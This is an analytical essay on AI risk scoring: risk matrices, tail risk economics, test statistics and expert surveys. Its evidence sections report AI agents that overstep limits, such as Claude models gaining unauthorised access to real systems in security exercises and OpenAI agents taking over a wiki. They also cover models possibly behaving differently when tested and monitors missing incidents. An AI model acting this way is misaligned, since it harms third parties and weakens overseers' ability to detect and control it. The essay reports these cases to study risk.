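The pilot's *Risk consequence rating advice* attached probabilities to the likelihood levels. "Rare" meant less than 5%, "unlikely" meant 5% to 30%, and "almost certain" meant 91% or more. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of some failure. Most failures would be minor, but one in a hundred would be severe. An assessor could rate this hazard in three ways.

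| What the assessor rates | Likelihood | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical failure | Unlikely (20%) | Minor | Low |
| The worst credible failure | Rare (0.2%) | Severe | Medium |
| The chance of any failure, with the harm of the worst | Unlikely (20%) | Severe | High |

The last row is a mistake, because it overstates the chance of severe harm a hundredfold. The first two rows are defensible. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance, assessors should rate the likelihood and consequence of each risk and consider system failure and misuse, but the guidance doesn't specify which outcome these ratings should describe.

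Rating the worst credible case is better than rating the typical one, but it has drawbacks. The assessor has to decide what counts as credible. If the worst credible case is the loss that one incident in 100 exceeds, hazards A and B have worst cases of 22 and 66 units, which fall in the same category on a tenfold scale. If it is the loss that one in 10,000 exceeds, their worst cases are 464 and 4,329, which fall in different categories. Two assessors who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about the rating because one of them counts rarer losses as credible. The rating also leaves out frequent small losses. Finally, worse cases are usually less likely, so the method tends to classify hazards as rare and severe, a combination that Australia's matrix rates only as medium.

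Some people who worry about catastrophe still favour risk matrices. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. They looked for techniques that can account for improbable, high-impact events, and "strongly recommended" risk matrices because they help people compare and prioritise risks. But they use matrices to evaluate risks that other techniques have already analysed, and warn companies against relying on any single technique.

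On this view, a cell labels a conclusion that somebody has reached by better methods. This answers the three premises well if decision makers see the fuller analysis and can act on it, but less well if the label alone determines what an organisation must do.

### What a medium rating requires

In Australia, the assessment can end early if every rating is low and the approving officer agrees. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, a medium or high rating leads to a full assessment, and the agency using the system must then record how it will reduce the risk.

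Only a high rating makes senior oversight compulsory. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires a government agency with a high-risk system to report it to the agency's accountable official and put it under a designated board or a senior executive. An agency that deploys such a system must also report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months. For a medium-risk system, the agency only has to consider whether a board or senior executive should govern it.

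The published matrix rates a rare, severe harm as medium, the same as an almost certain, insignificant one. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes insignificant consequences as "inconsequential glitches with no real harm to the public". Its examples of severe consequences include breaches that jeopardise national security and "a lasting negative impact on the economy". The cell for rare, severe harms has no upper limit on severity or lower limit on likelihood, so it gives the same rating to a 4% chance of a disaster and a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster.

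Changing that cell to high would have broken Cox's rule against high (red) cells where likelihoods go down to zero. The designers could instead have split the "rare" level into 1% to 5%, 0.1% to 1%, and below 0.1%, then rated a severe harm high in the first two and medium in the third.

#### The highest rating

The tool rates eight categories of risk, including discrimination, privacy, security and public confidence. The overall rating is the highest of the eight, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, so a low rating in one category cannot offset a high rating in another. But if all the severe risks are rare, each can be rated medium at most, and the highest of several medium ratings is still medium.

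The rule also takes no account of how many severe risks there are. If a system had a separate 4% chance of severe harm in each of the eight categories, and these were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.96⁸ = 28%

The pilot's definitions would make that "unlikely", and an unlikely, severe harm is a high risk. The eight ratings would still produce an overall rating of medium. (If one breach would cause all eight harms together, the chance stays at 4%, but the breach is worse than any of the eight rows suggests.)

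#### The higher rating when in doubt

Another of the Digital Transformation Agency's rules accounts better for rare severe losses. When assessors are uncertain or disagree about a rating, they must "choose the higher rating". If they can't tell whether the chance of a severe failure is 3% or 8%, they have to use the rating for 8%. Canada's rule for unknown answers has the opposite effect.

Assessors may often be unable to rule out a 5% probability of failure for a new AI system with a short record, so applying this rule honestly could catch many cases that the matrix would otherwise miss. How many it catches depends on what evidence assessors accept for calling a failure rare. The rule has no effect once everyone agrees that a failure is rare, even if nobody knows how much harm it could do, because "severe" is already the top consequence.

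### Splitting one hazard into many rows

Assessors can also understate a severe risk by splitting it across rows, even if they estimate every probability correctly. Suppose an AI system has an 8% chance of causing a severe leak, half from attackers and half from staff mistakes. Entered as a single row, the leak is unlikely and severe, so its rating is high. If assessors instead enter each cause separately at 4%, both rows are rare and severe, and each is rated only medium.

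Splitting a risk across several rows can make it look smaller. If an assessor divides a 30% chance of severe harm equally among seven causes, each row has a probability of about 4.3% and is rated medium. This can happen unintentionally, because listing causes separately is good engineering. A control that stops attackers, for example, may do nothing about staff mistakes. The remedy is to keep the separate rows for choosing controls, but to add up the probabilities of all the rows that lead to the same harm before rating that harm. If the causes can occur together, the sum slightly overstates the chance that at least one occurs, so the error is on the safe side.

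General-purpose tools can be split too. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies assess a product such as Microsoft Copilot either as one complex use case, taking the actions that fit its highest level of risk, or use by use, taking the actions that fit each one.

Separate assessments are useful because the controls for handling benefit claims would be excessive for tidying up meeting notes. But suppose staff use the product for ten tasks, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing the same sensitive records. A leak from any one task would be rare and severe, so each task is rated medium. The chance that at least one task exposes the records is 9.6%, which makes the product as a whole high risk. A single assessment would give that rating only if the assessor estimated the chance of a leak across all ten tasks, rather than copying the rating of the riskiest one.

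### Rating deployments one at a time

The same loss of information can happen across organisations. If N independent systems each have a probability p of a severe failure in a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 systems each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe failure in a year, the chance of at least one such failure that year is 9.5%. Each system is far below the 5% limit for "rare", and all 1,000 assessors may have rated their systems correctly, but the government that owns the systems still faces a severe failure about once in ten years.

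AI systems often aren't independent, because many run on the same few models. AI Tracker, a website that follows Australian agencies' published statements about AI, lists Microsoft Copilot products in its entries for the Department of Social Services, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Australian Digital Health Agency, though some of these are trials. A flaw in a shared product, or a bad update from its supplier, could affect all three agencies at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

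The next table compares three versions of the 1,000 systems. In all three, each system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a year. In the middle column, a tenth of that chance comes from a shared fault that would bring down all the systems, and the rest comes from faults that affect only one system.

| Failures in a year | All independent | One-tenth shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
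| At least 1 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| At least 10 | Less than 1 in 10^16 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| All 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Expected number | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sharing a model therefore lowers the chance of any failure, from 9.5% to 0.01% in the extreme case. But when the shared model fails, all 1,000 systems fail together, so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that sharing is much safer. As the middle column shows, a mass failure is a realistic possibility even if a shared fault accounts for only a small part of each system's risk.

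Real deployments won't match any column exactly. Agencies give the same model different data, instructions and permissions, so one fault might disable only half of the systems. An analyst would need to estimate how many systems share each component that could fail. They couldn't get this from the individual ratings, because all 1,000 forms would contain the same entries whichever column was true.

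Somebody also has to be responsible for the total. Australian agencies' internal registers, which list their AI uses and risk ratings, are a sensible place to start. But agencies must report a use to the Digital Transformation Agency only if it is rated high, so a thousand medium-rated uses could be recorded only in the registers of the agencies that rated them.

### When expected loss is a poor guide

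The expected number of failures is 0.1 in all three columns. If each failure costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, whether the systems fail one at a time or all together at a cost of $1 billion. Expected loss is a good basis for decisions when an organisation faces many independent risks and can afford the loss from any one of them, because gains and losses then roughly average out over time.

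Expected loss works badly when one loss would end the organisation. The insurer's possible $30 million leak has an expected loss of only $30,000 a year. With $25 million in reserves, the insurer could pay that amount every year indefinitely, but it couldn't survive the leak. Expected loss is also inaccurate if an analyst counts failures and assumes that each does the same harm. For example, a hospital whose AI system fails can divert patients to other hospitals unless their systems have failed too.

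Even where expected loss is the right measure, an average of past losses can be a bad estimate of it. An organisation that has recorded 100 losses from hazard B has about an even chance of having seen none above 92 units. In that case, those losses would average about 4 units, compared with a true average of 11.

#### Weitzman's argument

Economists often account for ruinous losses by giving each lost dollar more weight as people get poorer. In one standard formula, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen by 99%.

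In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some risks the average of this value has no limit.

1. If changes in the logarithm of consumption follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) of known width, collapses are so improbable that the average is finite.
2. Nobody knows the width. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fatter tail.
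3. As the collapse gets deeper on the logarithmic scale, its probability now falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. The exponential always wins in the end, so the average is infinite.

More data makes the tail thinner but can't change the third step, because the number of observations is always finite. Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. To remove it, he sets a floor D below which consumption can't fall, and links it to a number λ that represents how much society would pay to avoid a catastrophe. When η is 2, the formula is

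D = 1/(1 + λ)

A λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. This tenfold drop in the floor raises the value of a dollar there about a hundredfold. In Weitzman's dismal theorem, the average grows without limit as λ does. The result of a cost-benefit analysis may therefore depend on λ, which nobody knows. For a risk with thin tails, an analyst can ignore outcomes beyond some point and show that this barely changes the result. Weitzman argues that there is no such general assurance for fat tails.

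#### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it hits. Nordhaus finds this absurd for probabilities like 10^(−20), and notes that societies tolerate tiny risks of total ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

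A fat tail also isn't enough by itself to make the average value of an extra dollar infinite. If 1/C has a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the average is finite whenever η is less than a. To estimate a, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated exponent was 4.22 for all the disasters in the sample, 2.36 (± 0.75) for falls of more than 70%, and 2.31 (± 0.43) for the 30 largest in a variant of the analysis. Nordhaus concludes that the tail is not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply.

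The margin is narrower than it looks in the paper. Nordhaus sets the threshold for η at a + 1, apparently because the derivation uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent estimated from the data. If the threshold is a instead, Weitzman's illustrative η of 2 is still below all three estimates, but the two estimates for the largest disasters are too imprecise to rule out an exponent below 2.

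Nordhaus also argues that evidence can limit the tail. Ice cores covering 400,000 years suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated such bounds and objected that they replace infinity with a large number whose size depends on the bound. That objection is much weaker when the bound comes from measurements than when it is arbitrary. According to Corey Dethier, the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions.

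Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that cost-benefit analysis generally breaks down when tails are fat. But the result can still depend on how far into the tail an analyst looks, and Nordhaus agrees that analysts should watch for this. Weitzman exempts risks that can damage only a small part of what a person or a society has. Most individual AI deployments probably pose risks of this kind, though a model that runs much of an economy's software might be an exception.

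#### How far into the tail to look

Nordhaus suggests a test that works for either kind of risk. Suppose planners ignore any earthquake with a yearly probability below 1%, and decide that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They then lower the cut-off to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, and recalculate the distance each time. If it stays near 100 metres, the tail doesn't matter much. If it grows but levels off, the tail matters, and Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, tail dominance is strong and there is no best distance.

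The same test separates hazards A and B. This table shows the expected loss from one incident when an analyst leaves out the largest losses.

| Share of cases left out | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Worst 0.1% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Worst 0.01% | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Worst 0.001% | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| None | 3.0 | 11.0 |

Suppose a safeguard would prevent the whole loss and cost 5 units for each incident it prevents. It is never worth buying for A. For B, it looks well worth buying if the analyst counts every case, but not if the analyst leaves out the worst 1%. An assessor who isn't sure which kind of hazard a new system presents can at least run the calculation with two or three cut-offs and see whether the decision changes.

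## What evidence can justify rating an AI failure as rare

The expected-loss calculations so far have taken each probability as given. In a real assessment, the assessor has to supply it, and usually enters "rare" for a severe AI failure. Tests, incident records or expert opinion can support that rating, but each is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Clean tests and the rule of three

Suppose an organisation tests an AI system n times and sees no failures. If every test has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

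(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Ten thousand clean tests still allow 3 failures in every 10,000 uses. For a product with a billion uses a day, that is up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests alone can't show it. (One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.)

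Likelihood on a risk form often refers to a year rather than a single use, which makes "rare" much harder to support. If a system has N uses a year, showing that the chance of any failure in that year is below 5% takes

n = N × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58N

clean tests, or 58 years' worth of use. An internal tool with 1,000 uses a year would need about 58,000. By contrast, 59 clean tests are enough to show that fewer than 5% of uses fail. A form that defines "rare" as "less than 5%" without naming the unit lets an assessor choose between these two standards.

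### What the rule takes for granted

Even 3/n is too low if the tests are not independent. Ten thousand tests may consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each. If each scenario either always causes a failure or never does, the organisation has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. One incident consisted of four runs of the same exercise, in which Claude attacked the same target each time.

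The tests also have to resemble real use. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Its pre-release audits found no sign of misalignment this severe, and the company describes building representative tests as an open research problem. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own safety argument.

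The rule also fails against attackers, because they don't pick their inputs at random. If one phrasing in a million gets a dangerous answer, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker needs to find it only once and can then share it.

Results for one model may not hold for the next. When Anthropic recreated part of an incident in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The rate fell in this case, but an organisation whose supplier replaces the model can't know whether it has risen or fallen without testing again.

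Finally, the bound assumes that every failure is detected. If the checker catches only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so missing half of them doubles it. This is a practical problem when AI models do the checking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an automated grader that did not consistently flag an agent's unauthorised data collection.

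A narrow system can come close to meeting all these conditions. For example, a random sample of last year's forms is a good test for a system that sorts one kind of form, if nobody gains by fooling it and its owner controls the updates. Sometimes permissions provide better evidence than testing, because an assistant without permission to delete files can't delete them, however it behaves. The "rare" rating then depends on whether the permissions are set correctly, which is easier to check than the assistant's behaviour but still not certain. In all four incidents that Anthropic analysed, the model had no internet access according to the instructions, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

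### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to make up for this difference by getting more information from each test. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try, so they measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour.

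Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests a simple pattern for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test set, then extend the curve to larger values of n. In this invented example, the first two rows come from tests and the rest from the formula.

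| Riskiest queries | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each tenfold step halves the number of zeros. If this pattern holds for all queries, a test that takes one answer to each of 1,000 queries has a 0.6% chance of showing a failure. With 100,000 queries, the chance is about 44%.

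The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the elicitation probabilities came from four models. In most cases, this was the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

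The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Such forecasts are useful as warnings but are a weak basis for choosing between "rare" and "unlikely".

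The method also worked on ordinary instructions not written as attacks. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no job description in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

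Newer methods estimate small probabilities directly. *Importance sampling* makes a rare event more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version that alters a model's internal activity to make it less safe and collects harmful answers. It then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so answers that the alteration made much more likely count for much less. For a given query, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

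Another approach splits a rare event into steps. If one answer in ten passes a first level of badness, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six steps are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million without sampling millions of answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

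Very small estimates are hard to check. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that agreed closely with ordinary sampling wherever the researchers ran both, but they don't claim it is accurate for much smaller probabilities. Jones and colleagues likewise checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times beyond the test set, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, so their forecasts don't account for attackers who adapt.

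All these methods need somebody to define the failure first. A program can recognise instructions for making chlorine gas, so a researcher can forecast how often a model will give them. Nobody could have forecast the security incidents this way without first thinking of them.

### One behaviour, four frequencies

Incident records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions and acting on real websites when it should not have. The known cases had minimal impact, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than the security incidents. They still show that such behaviour happens, which a clean test record would not have shown.

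Estimating the likelihood of a failure from incident counts requires a denominator, and there are several to choose from. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four security incidents, and the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

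| What counts as a trial | Runs with unauthorised actions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Every transcript in the wider search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Security tests in the first scan, with possible internet access | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| The UK institute's runs of one model | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Simulated exercise with one model | Roughly 80% | 4 in 5 |

The actions in these rows differ in kind and severity, so the rows are not four measurements of one quantity. But an assessor could cite the first row to support "rare" and the last to support "almost certain". The difference comes mostly from how often each set of runs contained the conditions that lead to trouble:

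P(failure) = P(conditions) × P(failure given the conditions)

A company can use a failure's frequency only if it knows the conditions under which it was measured. Those conditions may almost never arise for a company that uses Claude to summarise meetings, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A company that runs security exercises needs a figure much closer to those in the last two rows.

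The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is some reassurance, but how much depends on how well the search worked. It did find the four known incidents again, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so this check can't rule out a search that misses half. The worst cases may also be harder to spot than the rest. Some of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the incident that concerned the company most, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated.

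### Late and missing reports

OpenAI's published cases show how long detection can take. By mid-October 2026, the company had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaving agents, according to Forlini. Most dated from May or June, and months passed before the company found them or made them public. The four most recently disclosed incidents all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical.

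An assessor at OpenAI checking the incident log in July would therefore have seen too few incidents from June. Insurers face the same problem with claims that arrive years after an accident. They correct for it by dividing the number of claims reported so far by the share that usually arrives by that point. If half of all incidents come to light within three months, an assessor who knows of two incidents from last quarter would estimate that about four occurred. The correction fails when the log is empty, because zero divided by a half is zero. It also requires records of how long past incidents took to be reported, which don't exist for a new kind of system.

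Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one that OpenAI acknowledged after independent researchers documented it. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant website that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

Counts also depend on who is counting and what they include. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The 19 published cases are consistent with this figure because one case can affect many organisations and some notifications may concern minor events. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly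 acted against a user's intention. None of these counts comes with the number of times agents could have misbehaved, so they can show that a failure is possible and roughly what it looks like, but not that it is rare.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

When tests and records don't provide enough evidence, assessors turn to expert opinion. The survey by Saeri and colleagues, a project of MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each AI risk over the next five years, rather than give a single likelihood. The levels were negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equivalent damage to things like democracy.

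The 272 experts came from 37 countries and estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The table shows their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 for four of the 18 risks above 10%, assuming organisations and governments carry on as usual. The last column instead assumes practical, cost-effective mitigation.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation |
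|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the average answer, and individual experts' answers varied far more. The width of the interval for dangerous capabilities implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of 14 to 31 percentage points, depending on how many experts rated that risk. Saeri and colleagues report that, when rating severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Experts also disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime.

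The averages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts have no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths rather than a million.

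The format may also bias answers in the same direction. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might split 100 points evenly across the five severity levels, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The same expert might tick "rare" on an ordinary form because no catastrophe has happened yet, and neither answer would contain any information about the risk.

Organisations can't copy these probabilities onto their own forms, because the figures describe harm to the whole world from all AI systems. Even for a government assessing AI as a whole, whether a risk counts as rare would depend on the period assessed. The risk at the top of the table has a 21.5% chance over five years, or about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. If "rare" means less than 5%, that risk is rare on a one-year form but not on a five-year one.

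A summary can also hide the chance of catastrophe that an expert gave. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots each risk as a point, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. If significant harm means level 3 or worse, two different risks can land on the same point. One might have a 20% chance of level 2, 60% of level 3 and 20% of level 4, and the other a 20% chance of level 1, 60% of level 3 and 20% of level 5. Both have an expected severity of 3 and an 80% chance of significant harm, but only the second can be catastrophic (level 5). The website lets users open the full distributions, where an assessor should look for tail risk.

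### Low probability and missing evidence

Experts gave low ratings to one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for such harm, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. A risk form has no place for such a warning, so a low likelihood rating looks the same whether it reflects evidence that a failure is rare or uncertainty about it.

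| What the organisation knows | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million clean, representative tests | 3 in a million | Rare |
| 20 clean, representative tests | 14% | Rare |
| No tests and no recorded incidents | Anything up to 100% | Rare |
| Nobody has thought of the failure | Anything up to 100% | No row on the form |

The first row gives an estimated low probability, while the second and third mostly reflect an absence of evidence, even though the best guess in all three may be that failures almost never happen. One failure after a million clean tests would still leave the system looking very safe, but one failure after 20 would suggest a rate of about 5%. More testing would therefore be a waste in the first case but should come before deployment in the second and third.

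The fourth row is the hardest to deal with. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that frontier AI differs from fields like medicine because so many of its possible harms are in the last group. A new drug may damage the liver at an unknown rate, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like. Someone assessing an AI system may not know what to look for, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

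Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Similarly, the US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific hypothetical terrorist attack. Writing a scenario down gives the failure a row on the form, though it doesn't show how likely the failure is. Spelling out every step can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster may then look much less plausible.

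For failures that have a row, an assessor can keep the two kinds of "rare" apart by rating the highest probability that the evidence doesn't rule out and writing the evidence next to the rating. Australia's instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt supports this. With 20 clean tests, the highest probability is 14% per use, which is "unlikely" on the Australian pilot's scale, and a severe harm rated "unlikely" is a high risk. Another 39 clean tests would bring the figure below 5% and justify "rare", provided that the form's rating is for a single use.

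## Whether scoring improves decisions, and what could replace it

The main attraction of scoring is its speed, and running 39 more tests to justify one entry on a form would slow it down. Officials in New South Wales can rate an AI system in 15 minutes, so an organisation with 200 systems could score them all in 50 hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full numerical analysis of one risk can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

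### The case for scoring

Nobody would pay for 200 such analyses. Without a score, most of those systems would get a quick opinion from whoever was in the meeting, and a score has advantages over that. Dawes's evidence suggests that even a crude sum predicts ordinary outcomes better than expert intuition does. A form also makes people discuss questions they might have skipped. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) notes that many risk managers use a matrix as a prompt to think through what could happen and what they could do about it. It also argues that vague words do more harm than rough numbers. Intelligence analysts, for example, have used "serious possibility" for odds from 20/80 to 80/20.

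Scoring also leaves a record that people can check for mistakes, unlike an unrecorded conversation. Canada's payroll department published its answers to the scoring questions, so anyone can see that its AI assistant wrongly received 2 risk points for sparing staff dull work.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended matrices in 2023. They also encouraged companies to use checklists so teams could handle routine decisions that could add up to a larger risk. But they warned that the techniques they reviewed "will not be sufficient to assess catastrophic risks from AI", and told companies to also test models for dangerous capabilities. Their advice predates the EU's Code of Practice and the numerical models of AI-assisted cybercrime published in 2025.

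A score is most useful for deciding which systems need a closer look. Suppose 10 of the 200 systems are dangerous, and a full analysis costs $50,000 and always finds the problem. Analysing every system would cost $10 million. If a score picks out 40 systems, including 9 of the dangerous ones, analysing those costs $2 million. Using the score saves $8 million but misses one dangerous system, which is worthwhile if that system's expected loss is below $8 million. The loss is probably below that for a chatbot that misquotes prices, but it may not be for a system that could leak every customer's file. A matrix is most likely to underrate rare, severe risks like this.

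### How people read a risk matrix

The value of a risk matrix also depends on whether people understand it. Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. The risks were imaginary floods, and each likelihood level was five times as high as the one below.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which flood's likelihood the local council had reduced the most. All four groups did badly, averaging between 7.2 and 7.8 correct answers. Only the logarithmic matrix group scored reliably higher than the text group, by about half a question.

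The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Each level was explained either in a separate key or on the axes (or, for the text version, in the paragraph itself). The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 18.

| Labels | Explanation of levels | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
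|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference, raising the average from 7.6 to 10.4. Part of this gain was trivial, because some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read the answer off the new labels. But when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out, the effect size fell by only about a sixth. The matrix itself mattered much less. With the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key, people who read plain text did slightly better than people who saw either matrix.

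If every step really is fivefold, the better labels also make it safe to multiply likelihood by severity. With the usual labels, a hazard at likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, below the 6 scored by a hazard at likelihood 2 and severity 3. With the new labels, the first scores 1 × 625 = 625 and the second 5 × 25 = 125, which is the right order. Sutherland and colleagues simply told participants that the steps were fivefold. They modelled their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, where the likelihood levels do rise fivefold but the impact levels are only ordinal.

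Professionals may respond differently. In the first experiment, the layout made no detectable difference to people who already had experience with matrices, though the group was so small that the experiment could have missed an effect. These people were also answering a 20-minute survey rather than making a real launch decision.

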